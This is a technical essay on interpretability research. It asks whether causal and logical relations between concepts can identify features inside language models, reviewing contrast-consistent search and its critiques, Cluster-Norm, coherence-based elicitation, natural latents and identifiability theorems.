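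The links are also only rough evidence of conditional dependence. Activations that are zero about 99.9% of the time are far from Gaussian, so a coefficient of zero doesn't establish independence. The shuffled copies show that a link isn't noise, but not that it is direct, because shuffling removes both direct and indirect relations. The method also considers only correlated features, so it can miss the dependence that a collider creates between two uncorrelated causes.

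### Dependent in text or dependent in the world?

Two things are independent or dependent only relative to some set of cases, so even a perfect method would leave open which set it describes. Whether smoking and lung cancer are independent, for example, could have one answer across people and another across passages of text.

Suppose 1% of documents are medical, and each of these mentions asthma with probability 0.2 and gout with probability 0.2, independently. Other documents mention neither. Seeing the word "asthma" in a document then raises the probability that it mentions gout from 0.002 to 0.2, even if people with asthma are no more likely than anyone else to have gout. The two words are dependent because they share a topic, and they become independent once we know the topic. The words can also appear together when the diseases don't, as in a sentence saying that a patient has neither.

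Writers also leave out what readers already know, which researchers call reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that people rarely write about breathing, though they do it constantly. Similarly, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that the phrase "yellow banana" is less likely than "green banana". For this reason, *Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns against treating a model's next-token probabilities as the probabilities of events.

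Such selection can reverse a dependence. If magazines profile people with lung cancer mainly when they have never smoked, because those cases are surprising, smoking and lung cancer may correlate negatively among the people profiled. Being profiled is then a collider, like admission to graduate school in Pearl's example.

Plečko and colleagues found that models' probabilities scored low against American survey data, which fits this picture, since text is not a representative sample of people. They also conclude that a model with the wrong probabilities is not guaranteed to answer questions about interventions correctly, such as how much a vaccine would reduce deaths, even if it has the right causal graph. This doesn't mean the model is wrong about which arrows exist in the graph.

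The three methods also describe different things. In the latent conditional model, the probabilities are about which concepts the next token will express. Partial orthogonality is about similarity of meaning, and Jiang, Aragam and Veitch say that their "semantic independence" need not be statistical independence. The graph from Gemma 2 describes which features are active together on web text. None of the three measures how traits depend on each other across people, so researchers who want to use medical or economic relations to search for concepts in a model can't assume that its features follow the same graph.

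Another problem is that activations depend on the text researchers feed to the model. A feature that merely detects the word "smoking" and another that detects "cancer" will be statistically dependent across medical articles but independent across documents that combine the two words at random, so the graph would change even if the model stayed the same.

Learning about the model would require features that respond to what the text implies. For example, researchers could use case notes that say whether a patient smokes but not whether the patient has cancer, and test whether smoking affects a feature for an abnormal X-ray. If the features follow the textbook graph, in which smoking affects the X-ray only through cancer, smoking should no longer affect that feature once the researchers add the cancer diagnosis to the notes.

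## Could known relations between concepts narrow the search for them inside a model?

To check whether a model's features relate to each other as the concepts they stand for do, researchers must know which feature stands for which concept. *Searching for a Model's Concepts by Their Shape* (Hänni, 2023) proposes using the relations between concepts to find the features. Researchers would list relations that a set of concepts must satisfy, then search the model's hidden states for features that satisfy them too. Hänni wrote the essay for a small research team, which had not yet run any of the new experiments the essay suggests.

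### Turning relations into a search

An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, and sometimes nobody can supply the labels. Suppose a model assigns values to possible outcomes, but we have no idea what those values are. We still know something about how they should relate. The value of a fair coin toss between outcomes A and B, for example, should lie halfway between the values of A and B. To measure how badly a candidate feature f violates this relation, one can add up

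(f(coin toss between A and B) − ½ f(A) − ½ f(B))²

over many choices of A and B. This is a loss term, a quantity that the search tries to make small. Other relations get their own terms, and the total is

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …,

where each weight λ sets how much one relation matters. An ordinary probe is the special case in which every relation fixes the feature's value on one labelled example.

A feature that never changes satisfies the coin-toss relation perfectly, so a search also needs a term that rewards variation. Even then, other quantities would satisfy the relation. For example, the expected number of people present in an outcome averages in the same way as the outcome's value. Hänni therefore recommends asking what else would satisfy the list of relations, and adding relations that the alternatives violate. But a long list may include a relation that doesn't hold in the model's thinking,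 and the search would then be for features that don't exist.

The idea resembles Ramsification, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which gives meaning to a theory's new terms without defining them one at a time. Hänni's example is a toy theory: "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning." We treat "electron" and "charge" as blanks and fill them with whatever makes the sentences true as often as possible. But it isn't clear which meanings we may choose from, and some contrived meaning will probably fit as well as the natural one. Hänni proposes solving both problems by choosing only from the features of a trained network, which has learned them because they are useful.

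### Truth as a test case

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried something like this for truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a four-step method that looks for a truth feature without using labels.

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
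2. Record the model's hidden state for each version. From every "Yes" state, subtract the average of all the "Yes" states, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the search could simply find the feature that tells the two words apart.
3. Convert each adjusted state h into a probability with p = σ(θ · h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.
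4. Choose θ and b to minimise the average, over all questions, of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the probabilities of the two answers to sum to one, which a probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy. The second term requires at least one of the two probabilities to be close to zero, which a probe that always outputs 0 would satisfy. Neither probe satisfies both terms. A probe that always outputs k has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k², which is never below 0.2, while a confident and consistent probe can have a loss close to zero.

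The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of statements is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, but they also describe a method that doesn't. If two statements fall in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that contains this joint statement must be the false one.

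On ten datasets and five models, all from 2022 or earlier, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd answers in front of the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to recover correct answers from inside the model even when its output was wrong, but the unusual prompt may have caused the drop in output accuracy, rather than the falsehoods in it, because correct answers in the same position had a similar effect.

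### Any feature can satisfy the constraints

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these constraints. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. It could be whether the question contains the letter "k". Now set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms become

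(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

so the loss is as low as it can be. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such properties, and the constraints don't favour truth over any of them. A second theorem covers probes that output intermediate probabilities. For a slightly corrected version of the loss, it shows how to change any probe into one that sorts the questions in an arbitrary way and has exactly the same loss.

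The theorems don't show that a linear probe could pick out all these properties from a hidden state, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this. In one experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They then trained 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, on the model's hidden states. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

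In a more realistic version, the prompt stated that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have been detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than representing her opinion.

They conclude that such methods find whatever is most prominent in the hidden states. This agrees with a result from the original paper. Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the two hidden states for each question and found the single direction along which these differences vary most. This method uses none of the constraints, yet its accuracy was 70.1%, almost the same as that of CCS.

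Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the two methods agree. Let X and Y be the components of a pair of hidden states along some direction. After step 2 both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two parts are large when the components are far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last part adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A direction in which the pairs differ strongly will therefore do well on both CCS terms, whatever it represents. Once the paired prompts were chosen, the constraints did little to narrow the search further.

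### Would more constraints exclude more?

One reply is that CCS uses only one fact about truth, and that adding others would exclude more features. Hänni, Laurito and colleagues suggested some in *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, a request for comments posted before the 2023 essay. They hoped that requiring a feature to obey the axioms of probability would narrow the search considerably. For any two statements P and Q, for example, the probability of P should equal the probability of "P and Q" plus that of "P and not Q". Such rules might also replace the second CCS term, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1 even when the model should be unsure, as with a coin toss.

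A small example shows how much this could exclude. Take P, Q and the four statements that combine them: "P and Q", "P and not Q", "not P and Q", and "neither P nor Q". Suppose a feature labels each of the six as true or false, and gives the negation of each the opposite label. CCS allows all 2⁶ = 64 possible labelings. The sums allow only four, one for each combination of truth values for P and Q. A feature that depended on a random word would pass with probability 1/16 for one pair of statements, and with probability less than one in a trillion for ten unrelated pairs.

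But all four surviving labellings are coherent, and only one matches the facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist however many consistency rules researchers add. Tracking what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and a feature for any of these might satisfy the rules as well as the model's own beliefs do. Collin Burns had argued there would be only a few truth-like features, so researchers could check them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because language models can represent a great many features. Who is right depends on how many coherent sets of beliefs a model represents, and neither side gives a number.

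Extra rules might exclude the right feature. Wolf and colleagues found that frontier models' stated probabilities often violate the law of total probability. If a model's internal probabilities do the same, a search that requires features to obey the law could reject them in favour of a feature that fits it better. A commenter on the team's post also worried that the open models of the time might represent statements joined by "and" or "or" too poorly for a linear probe to detect whether they are true.

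### What followed

The Cluster-Norm paper, by Hänni, Laurito and others, tried to remove distractions instead of adding relations. A random word in the prompt, such as "banana" or "shed", is the same in both versions of a question, so subtracting one version's hidden state from the other's should cancel it. It may not cancel if the model also represents combinations, such as whether a prompt has exactly one of "positive" and "banana". The difference between the two versions then has one value in banana prompts and another in shed prompts. Subtracting a single overall average leaves the two groups on opposite sides of zero, each half the gap away, which looks like a yes-or-no property of the question.

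Laurito and colleagues therefore average the two hidden states for each question and group questions with similar averages. This average should reflect the random word but not the answer. They then subtract averages within each group, so that the random word's effect is constant wherever it could mislead the search. The table gives accuracies for Mistral 7B on film reviews.

| Method | Random word added | Alice's opinion added |
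|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with grouping | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Direction of largest difference | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Direction of largest difference with grouping | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Probe trained on labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Alice's opinion was generally less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had found. In Mistral, only a few CCS probes followed it. Grouping made almost no difference on another of their tests, in which an instruction to take each claim literally raised CCS's accuracy on true-or-false questions from 0.66 to 0.73. Laurito and colleagues say their method can't separate what the model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

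Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, applied constraints to a model's answers instead of its hidden states. Burns is also an author of this paper. The method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels with a high value of

α × (sum of log P(label | its example, all other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions).

The first part is large if the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all reflect one concept. The second part penalises labellings that break a simple rule, such as calling two different answers to one arithmetic problem correct. The search begins with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total improves, and sometimes when it doesn't, to avoid getting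 stuck early.

Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels in tests of common misconceptions and grade-school mathematics. The method correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels.

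They also built a task to make the method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing connects the sun with the model's idea of a good poem. In the successful tasks, the prompt rather than the constraints identified the concept, for example by asking which response was "more helpful and harmless". As stated, the rule for mathematics would even allow the model to label every answer as wrong, which would make each label easy to predict. Starting from a mixture of random labels may help the search avoid this.

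*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this method and related ones. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. When there is too little supervision to determine how a model should behave, maximising coherence favours the behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability. This helps if the researcher wants a concept that is already salient in the model, but not if they want a preference like the one about the sun.

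### Adding conditional independence

The relations in these experiments concern a single concept, truth. Conditional independence relates several concepts to each other, and a causal graph gives many such relations. Hänni's essay doesn't propose using these relations. The closest it comes is a footnote suggesting that a feature for "planet" should have the right relations to features for "star" and "gravity", and that Pearl's methods could recover causes from data on when features are active. No published experiment seems to have searched a language model for concepts this way, but the framework suggests how to do it.

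The relations could come from people, who would draw a causal graph and use d-separation to list the independences it implies. They could also come from the model's own answers to independence questions. Those answers might fit the model's concepts better than an expert's graph does, but GPT-4, for example, answered many of these questions incorrectly.

To score a candidate set of features, one needs a measure of dependence that can take a third variable into account. Conditional mutual information does this:

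I(X; Y | Z) = the sum, over all values of x, y and z, of P(x, y, z) × log₂ [P(x, y | z) / (P(x | z) P(y | z))].

The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, and positive otherwise. Leaving out Z gives the ordinary mutual information I(X; Y). The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose we want features for ice-cream sales (X), drownings (Y) and the season (Z), and the right ones follow the probabilities in the original example. The table compares the right features with some wrong choices.

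| Features in the roles of X, Y and Z | I(X; Y \| Z) | I(X; Y) | I(X; Z \| Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, drownings, season | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Three features that never change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three unrelated features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three copies of one feature | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Season, drownings, sales | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The graph implies only one independence, shown in the first column, and every row except the last satisfies it. A search that used only independences would therefore accept features that never change. Rewarding variation would exclude these but not the unrelated features. Requiring sales and drownings to be dependent excludes the unrelated features but not the copies. Only the requirement in the last column, that sales still depend on the season once drownings are known, excludes the copies. This matters in practice because dictionaries of features often contain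 near-duplicates. The search therefore needs the graph's dependences as much as its independences, and it could enforce them by adding a penalty whenever a required dependence falls below some minimum.

That minimum would have to allow for how often a feature is active. The mutual information between two features can't exceed the information in either one. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand contains only 0.011 bits, so by this measure it is almost the same as a feature that never changes. Researchers would need to choose texts in which the concepts vary more, without creating dependence between the concepts by how they choose.

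### What the relations leave open

The argument of Farquhar and colleagues also applies to conditional independence. Suppose we record the values of the right features on 10,000 texts, then shuffle those values among the texts, using the same shuffle for every feature. Every conditional mutual information stays the same, but the features no longer mean anything. We can exclude the shuffled features only by requiring that features be simple to compute from the hidden states, so the search depends heavily on having a good list of candidates.

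The search could also return real features for the wrong concepts. Suppose the model also has features for exposure to a virus, infection and a positive test. This chain is Markov equivalent to the fork, meaning that both imply the same conditional independencies, so a search for a common cause and its two effects could return these three features instead. Swapping sales and drownings in the fork also leaves the relations unchanged, so the relations alone can't distinguish their features.

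Adding a fourth concept can prevent the swap. Suppose the town's budget for lifeguards also affects drownings but is unrelated to the season. Drownings are then a collider and sales are not, which distinguishes the two. But the medical features could still be mistaken for these concepts if the model also has a feature for heatstroke, since infection and heatstroke both cause fever. Exposure, infection, fever and heatstroke would match sales, season, drownings and budget, in that order. A few labelled examples, such as texts that plainly describe summer, could identify the right set, and Hänni's framework allows for them.

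### How many relations would a search need?

The following numbers are an illustration, not estimates for any real model. Suppose a model has 1,000 features and we want to find the four that stand for sales, season, drownings and budget. There are

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 ≈ 10¹²

ways to assign features to the four roles. Suppose each relation holds by chance for a tenth of the wrong assignments, and that the relations are unrelated to each other. Twelve relations would then leave about one wrong assignment out of a trillion.

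Known relations can narrow the search only if they are correct. If each has a 75% chance of being true of the model's features, all twelve are true with probability 0.75¹², or about 3%. A strict filter, which rejects any assignment that breaks a relation, would reject the correct assignment about 97% of the time. A softer method would score each assignment by how many relations it satisfies. Four concepts have six pairs, each with four possible sets of known variables, so the graph supplies at most 24 relations, of which 7 are independences and 17 are dependences.

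| Relations used | Must satisfy at least | Chance that the right assignment passes | Wrong assignments expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 3% | 1 |
| 12 | 9 | 65% | 166,000 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.1% | almost none |
| 24 | 18 | 61% | 0.07 |
| 24 | 17 | 77% | 1.7 |

With 12 relations, soft scoring usually keeps the right assignment, but it also keeps 166,000 wrong ones. That is still far fewer than a trillion, and could provide a shortlist for other tests. With all 24 relations, soft scoring finds the right assignment more than half the time, whereas a strict filter almost always rejects it.

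Larger dictionaries need more relations. A relation that holds is 7.5 times as likely for the right assignment as for a wrong one (0.75/0.1), and a relation that fails is 3.6 times less likely (0.25/0.9). On average, each relation multiplies the odds in favour of the right assignment by about 3.3. The 131,000 features in the Gemma 2 dictionary allow about 3 × 10²⁰ assignments of four concepts, so finding the right one would take about 40 relations. Four concepts can't supply that many, but five can supply 80 and would need about 50. Searching for more concepts at once could therefore make the task easier, at least in the number of relations.

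Real relations are much less useful than this, because they overlap. If the feature in the role of the budget almost never changes, it satisfies five of the seven independences at once. If an expert leaves out one arrow, several relations will be wrong. The 24 relations may therefore narrow the search no more than a handful of relations that didn't overlap. A small first experiment could measure how often random sets of features in a real model satisfy the 24 relations, which would show whether a larger search is worth trying.

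### Checking the result

Features could still pass by coincidence, so researchers would want to intervene on the hidden states. Changing the season feature should change what the model predicts about both sales and drownings. If they hold the season feature fixed and change the sales feature, predictions about drownings should stay the same. The search doesn't use the results of these interventions, so they are a fairer test than measuring dependence again on the same texts.

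Hänni and colleagues suggested a similar check for a truth feature. A prompt states that X is a glarg if and only if it is a schmutzel, and that X is a glarg. If editing the hidden states to mark the second statement as false changes the model's answer about whether X is a schmutzel, the truth feature affects its reasoning. Hänni thought the check would probably fail, because the model may link the two words directly without using the truth of whole sentences. A failure might therefore mean either that the search found the wrong feature, or that the feature is right but the model computes its answer some other way. Hänni accepted that in the second case the feature could still be useful for reading what a model represents, though not for changing it.

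Editing features also wouldn't reliably distinguish a fork from a chain. Raising the sales feature may have the same effect as telling the model that sales are high, which should make summer and drownings more likely in both graphs. A better test would describe an intervention in the prompt, such as the city giving ice cream away. The season feature should stay the same if the model treats the season as the cause of sales, but move towards summer if it treats sales as the cause of the season.

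## When does structure determine a concept uniquely?

A search by relations can find a concept only if few wrong features satisfy the same relations. A latent variable is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, up to harmless changes such as a different scale. Several theorems give conditions for identifiability, but most don't use the relations between concepts, and researchers have hardly tested the theorems' assumptions on language models.

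### Why observations are not enough

Suppose two unobserved quantities, A and B, generate some data. They are independent, and each follows the same bell curve around zero. Now define

U = (A + B)/√2 and V = (A − B)/√2.

U and V are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and we can compute A and B from them. A model in which U and V generate the data therefore fits exactly as well. Knowing that the true variables are independent doesn't help us identify them as A and B, because U and V are independent too.

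A longer list of relations wouldn't help either if the features are jointly Gaussian, because their covariances then determine every conditional independence. Let C be the covariance matrix of the right features. Any matrix M with M C Mᵀ = C turns them into features with the same covariances, and therefore the same conditional independences. With two or more features, there are infinitely many such matrices. The new features are weighted sums of the old ones, so requiring features to be simple wouldn't exclude them, though it might exclude features with shuffled values.

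Real features are far from Gaussian, which can help. If the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian variables, one can usually recover the variables. But if the mixture can be any nonlinear function, the ambiguity returns. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues point out in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that learning latent variables without supervision has infinitely many correct solutions. Each theorem below adds an assumption that rules out most of these solutions.

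### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concept must also appear in another agent's model. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. The answer depends on two conditions.

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable.
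- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it in any sizeable part of the container, and once we know it, the positions and speeds of molecules in one part give us almost no information about those in a distant part.

The main theorem is that if Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice's is a function of Bob's. The proof is short:

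1. Compute Alice's latent from X₁, then again from X₂. By redundancy, the two copies always agree.
2. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two copies are independent too.
3. Two quantities that always agree can be independent only if they are constant. Once we know Bob's latent, Alice's therefore has only one possible value.

If Alice's latent also satisfies mediation, it is guaranteed to be a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker condition guarantees this. Bob could always use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

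### Approximate natural latents

Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors. Let ε₁ be the conditional mutual information between X₁ and X₂ given Bob's latent, and let ε₂ be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one observation. Then

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Bob's latent is the bias, and the two batches are exactly independent given the bias, so ε₁ = 0. Alice's latent is whichever side came up more often in the first batch. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch, except when the bias is close to one half. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's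 latent.

The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

The ice-cream example shows how hard the redundancy condition is to meet. Sales and drownings are independent given the season, but knowing whether sales are high leaves 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the season. The bound is then 1.44 bits, which is uninformative because it exceeds that original 1 bit. Bob could use sales as his latent and have no concept of seasons. Suppose instead that X₁ is sales at 25 shops and X₂ is whether anyone drowned at each of 25 beaches, with the same probabilities as before and everything independent given the season. Either observation then leaves less than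 0.002 bits of uncertainty about the season, so any latent that explains the link between shops and beaches must determine the season almost perfectly.

Redundancy is the easier condition to check in a language model. For example, either half of a document normally reveals its language, which a classifier could confirm. The theorem then implies that any variable in the model that makes the two halves independent must determine the language. But the hidden states from the first half, taken together, always make the halves independent under the model's own predictions, because the model predicts the second half from them. Applying the theorem to these states shows only that the language can be worked out from the first half, which we had already assumed. A useful result would require finding a much smaller variable that makes the halves independent.

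Even then, the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function from one latent to the other is, so a linear probe might not find it. The theorem also assumes that the two agents' predictions about the observations agree exactly, and the error bound doesn't cover disagreement. Wentworth and Lorell don't test the conditions on a trained network.

### Adding more datasets

Causal representation learning is the study of how to recover the latent variables behind data, often together with their causal relations. One approach is to compare several datasets that differ in known ways. Theorems about this approach usually need about as many datasets as latent variables, and there could be thousands of latent variables.

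Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, reduce this number by trying to recover only the concepts of interest. They assume the data come from a latent vector z through a function that never maps two different vectors to the same data point. A simple concept is a direction a, and its value is a · z. For photographs of objects, the value might be how red an object is.

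The method uses one unfiltered dataset and several filtered versions of it, in which the chosen concepts are roughly fixed at a given value. The filter keeps each data point with a probability that follows a bell curve centered on that value. Recovering n concepts typically takes n + 1 filtered datasets, or n + 2 datasets in all. Five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional latent space would need seven datasets instead of about 1,000.

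The case of one concept shows why this works. Let t be a data point's true value for the concept, and suppose we filter around b₁. The logarithm of how much more common the point is in the filtered dataset than in the original is

−(t − b₁)²/(2σ²) + a constant,

where σ is the width of the filter. This depends on how far t is from b₁, but not on which side it lies. A second dataset, filtered around b₂, gives a similar expression. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the squares and leaves

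(b₁ − b₂)t/σ² + a constant.

The two filtered datasets therefore determine t up to a scale and a shift. The original distribution of z also cancels, so the concepts can depend on each other in any way. With more concepts, the filters must also vary enough to separate them. In particular, for any two concepts, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second.

On synthetic data with two to four concepts, the method recovered the concepts' values well (R² between 0.94 and 0.99). In a different kind of test, Rajendran and colleagues tried to make LLaMA 7B, an open language model from 2023, more truthful by changing its hidden states. An earlier technique adds a fixed vector, such as the average difference between the hidden states for true and false answers. Rajendran and colleagues' version gives more weight to differences from questions that resemble the current one. The table shows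 accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, along with prediction loss. A higher loss is a sign of more damage to the model's other predictions.

| Direction added to the hidden states | Accuracy | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 2.16 |
| Random | 25.8% | 2.19 |
| From CCS | 26.2% | 2.21 |
| From a probe trained on labels | 27.0% | 2.21 |
| Average difference | 28.8% | 2.41 |
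| Weighted differences | 29.5% | 2.61 |

The new method gains 0.7 points over the average difference but disturbs the model more. It also doesn't test the theorem, because Rajendran and colleagues assume that the model already represents truth as a direction and that its training data were diverse enough to serve as the filtered datasets. Researchers could check the first assumption with probes, although the CCS experiments show that a probe can easily find some other feature instead of truth. The second would be hard to check because nobody filtered the training text by bell curves around the values of particular concepts.

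### What next-token prediction guarantees

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask what a language model's hidden states must contain if the model predicts the next token perfectly. They assume that a set of discrete concepts, c, generates both the text so far, x, and the next token, y, and that x and y are independent given c. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the concepts mediate between x and y. Any causal graph may link the concepts to each other.

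The result is that the last hidden state f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of log-probabilities:

f(x) ≈ A × (the list of log P(c | x) for every combination of concepts) + b.

The derivation starts from the same fact as that of Jiang and colleagues: the log-odds between two tokens equal the dot product of f(x) and the difference between the tokens' vectors. If there are enough tokens whose vectors differ in enough directions, these log-odds determine f(x). This is the diversity condition. A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions needs 4,097 suitable tokens. Bayes' rule then gives, for every c,

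P(y | x) = P(y | c) × P(c | x) / P(c | x, y).

Taking logarithms and averaging over c, with weights P(c | y), produces the linear mixture plus a leftover term involving P(c | x, y). To show that the leftover term is small, Liu and colleagues assume that the text and the next token together nearly determine the concepts, and that the tokens being compared have nearly the same implications for the concepts.

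These assumptions are more of a problem than they sound. Suppose the only concept is gender, men and women are equally common, and the next token is always "he" or "she". The next token is "he" in 90% of texts about men and "she" in 90% of texts about women. The linear formula then predicts that the log-odds of "he" are 0.8 times the log-odds that the text is about a man.

| P(male given the text) | True log-odds of "he" | Linear formula |
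|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 2.11 | 3.68 |
| 0.999 | 2.19 | 5.53 |

The formula is accurate while the text leaves gender open, but becomes less accurate as the text makes gender clearer. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because "he" and "she" have very different implications for gender. Suppose we instead choose two tokens that hardly depend on gender, with 51% and 49% in place of 90% and 10%. In the last row, the true value is then 0.04 and the formula gives 0.14. The gap is small, as the theorem requires, but only because both numbers are small. The formula's value is still more than three times the true value.

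The formula is exact if "he" follows only texts about men and "she" only texts about women. The next token then reveals the concept completely, as in the idealised language of Jiang and colleagues.

Anyone can check the diversity condition on an open model by computing the rank of a matrix of differences between token vectors. Liu and colleagues instead argue that random initialisation and training make a failure extremely unlikely. The other conditions refer to the full set of concepts behind ordinary text, which nobody can list.

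Their tests on language models are therefore indirect. For 27 concepts, such as male to female, they computed the direction in which hidden states differ between paired words and trained a classifier on the same hidden states. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, each classifier lined up with the direction for its own concept and much less with the others. This fits the theorem, but a classifier trained to separate two groups will usually line up with the difference between them anyway. In simulations, where they knew the concepts, accuracy was good for both sparse and dense causal graphs.

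### Separating the mixture

Even if hidden states are a linear mixture of log-probabilities, we don't know the mixture. If s is the list of log-probabilities, then for any invertible matrix M,

A s = (A M⁻¹)(M s),

so the jumbled list M s explains the hidden states as well as s does. The diversity of tokens links hidden states to outputs, but it doesn't separate one concept from another.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the concepts by assuming that only a few are active in any text. It first proves a version of the theorem in which the mixture contains one log-probability for each concept, rather than one for each combination of concepts. This version requires the text so far to determine nearly all the concepts, which is doubtful for ordinary text. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves gender open.

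The method resembles a sparse autoencoder but treats each feature as a log-probability. A value of zero means the concept is certainly present, since log 1 = 0. The penalty for having too many active concepts therefore applies to the probabilities, which are the exponentials of the features, rather than to the features themselves. In practice, the method replaces the exponential with a similar function that is easier to train with.

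Liu and colleagues trained it on hidden states from Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For the same 27 concepts, they measured how closely its features matched classifiers trained on labels. The best version had average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders.

Like these classifiers, the new method's features are linear functions of the hidden state, apart from a normalisation step. Sparse autoencoders set most features to zero, which may lower the features' correlation with a linear classifier even when they capture the concept. On 113 classification tasks with few labelled examples, the new features often did better, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They did better more consistently on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance through translation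 or random extra letters.

Sparsity can make the solution unique if the mixture and the way concepts occur together meet further conditions. We can measure how sparse the learned features are, but they are sparse partly because the method rewards sparsity, so we still have to assume that the model's concepts are sparse.

### Concepts that change behaviour

Goyal and colleagues look only for concepts that affect a chosen behaviour. Suppose a model classifies short biographies by whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Its output is usually "yes" for doctors and "no" for painters, but for accountants it depends on the person's gender. Grouping the biographies by the probability of "yes" gives four classes: high-income occupations, men in middle-income occupations, women in middle-income occupations, and low-income occupations.

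The key assumption is that, for every concept, there is a pair of classes where getting from one to the other requires changing only that concept. Here gender alone separates the two middle classes, and occupation alone separates the low class from the middle ones. Goyal and colleagues also assume that the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts.

Their algorithm adds a small layer after the model's last layer, with one number for each concept, and trains it on two objectives:

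1. The numbers must predict the class. In theory, this recovers the concepts up to a linear transformation and a shift, so gender and occupation could still be mixed together.
2. For each pair of classes, the algorithm guesses a change to a single number. It then looks for two examples, one from each class, that differ by this change. Across all pairs, the changes must involve every number.

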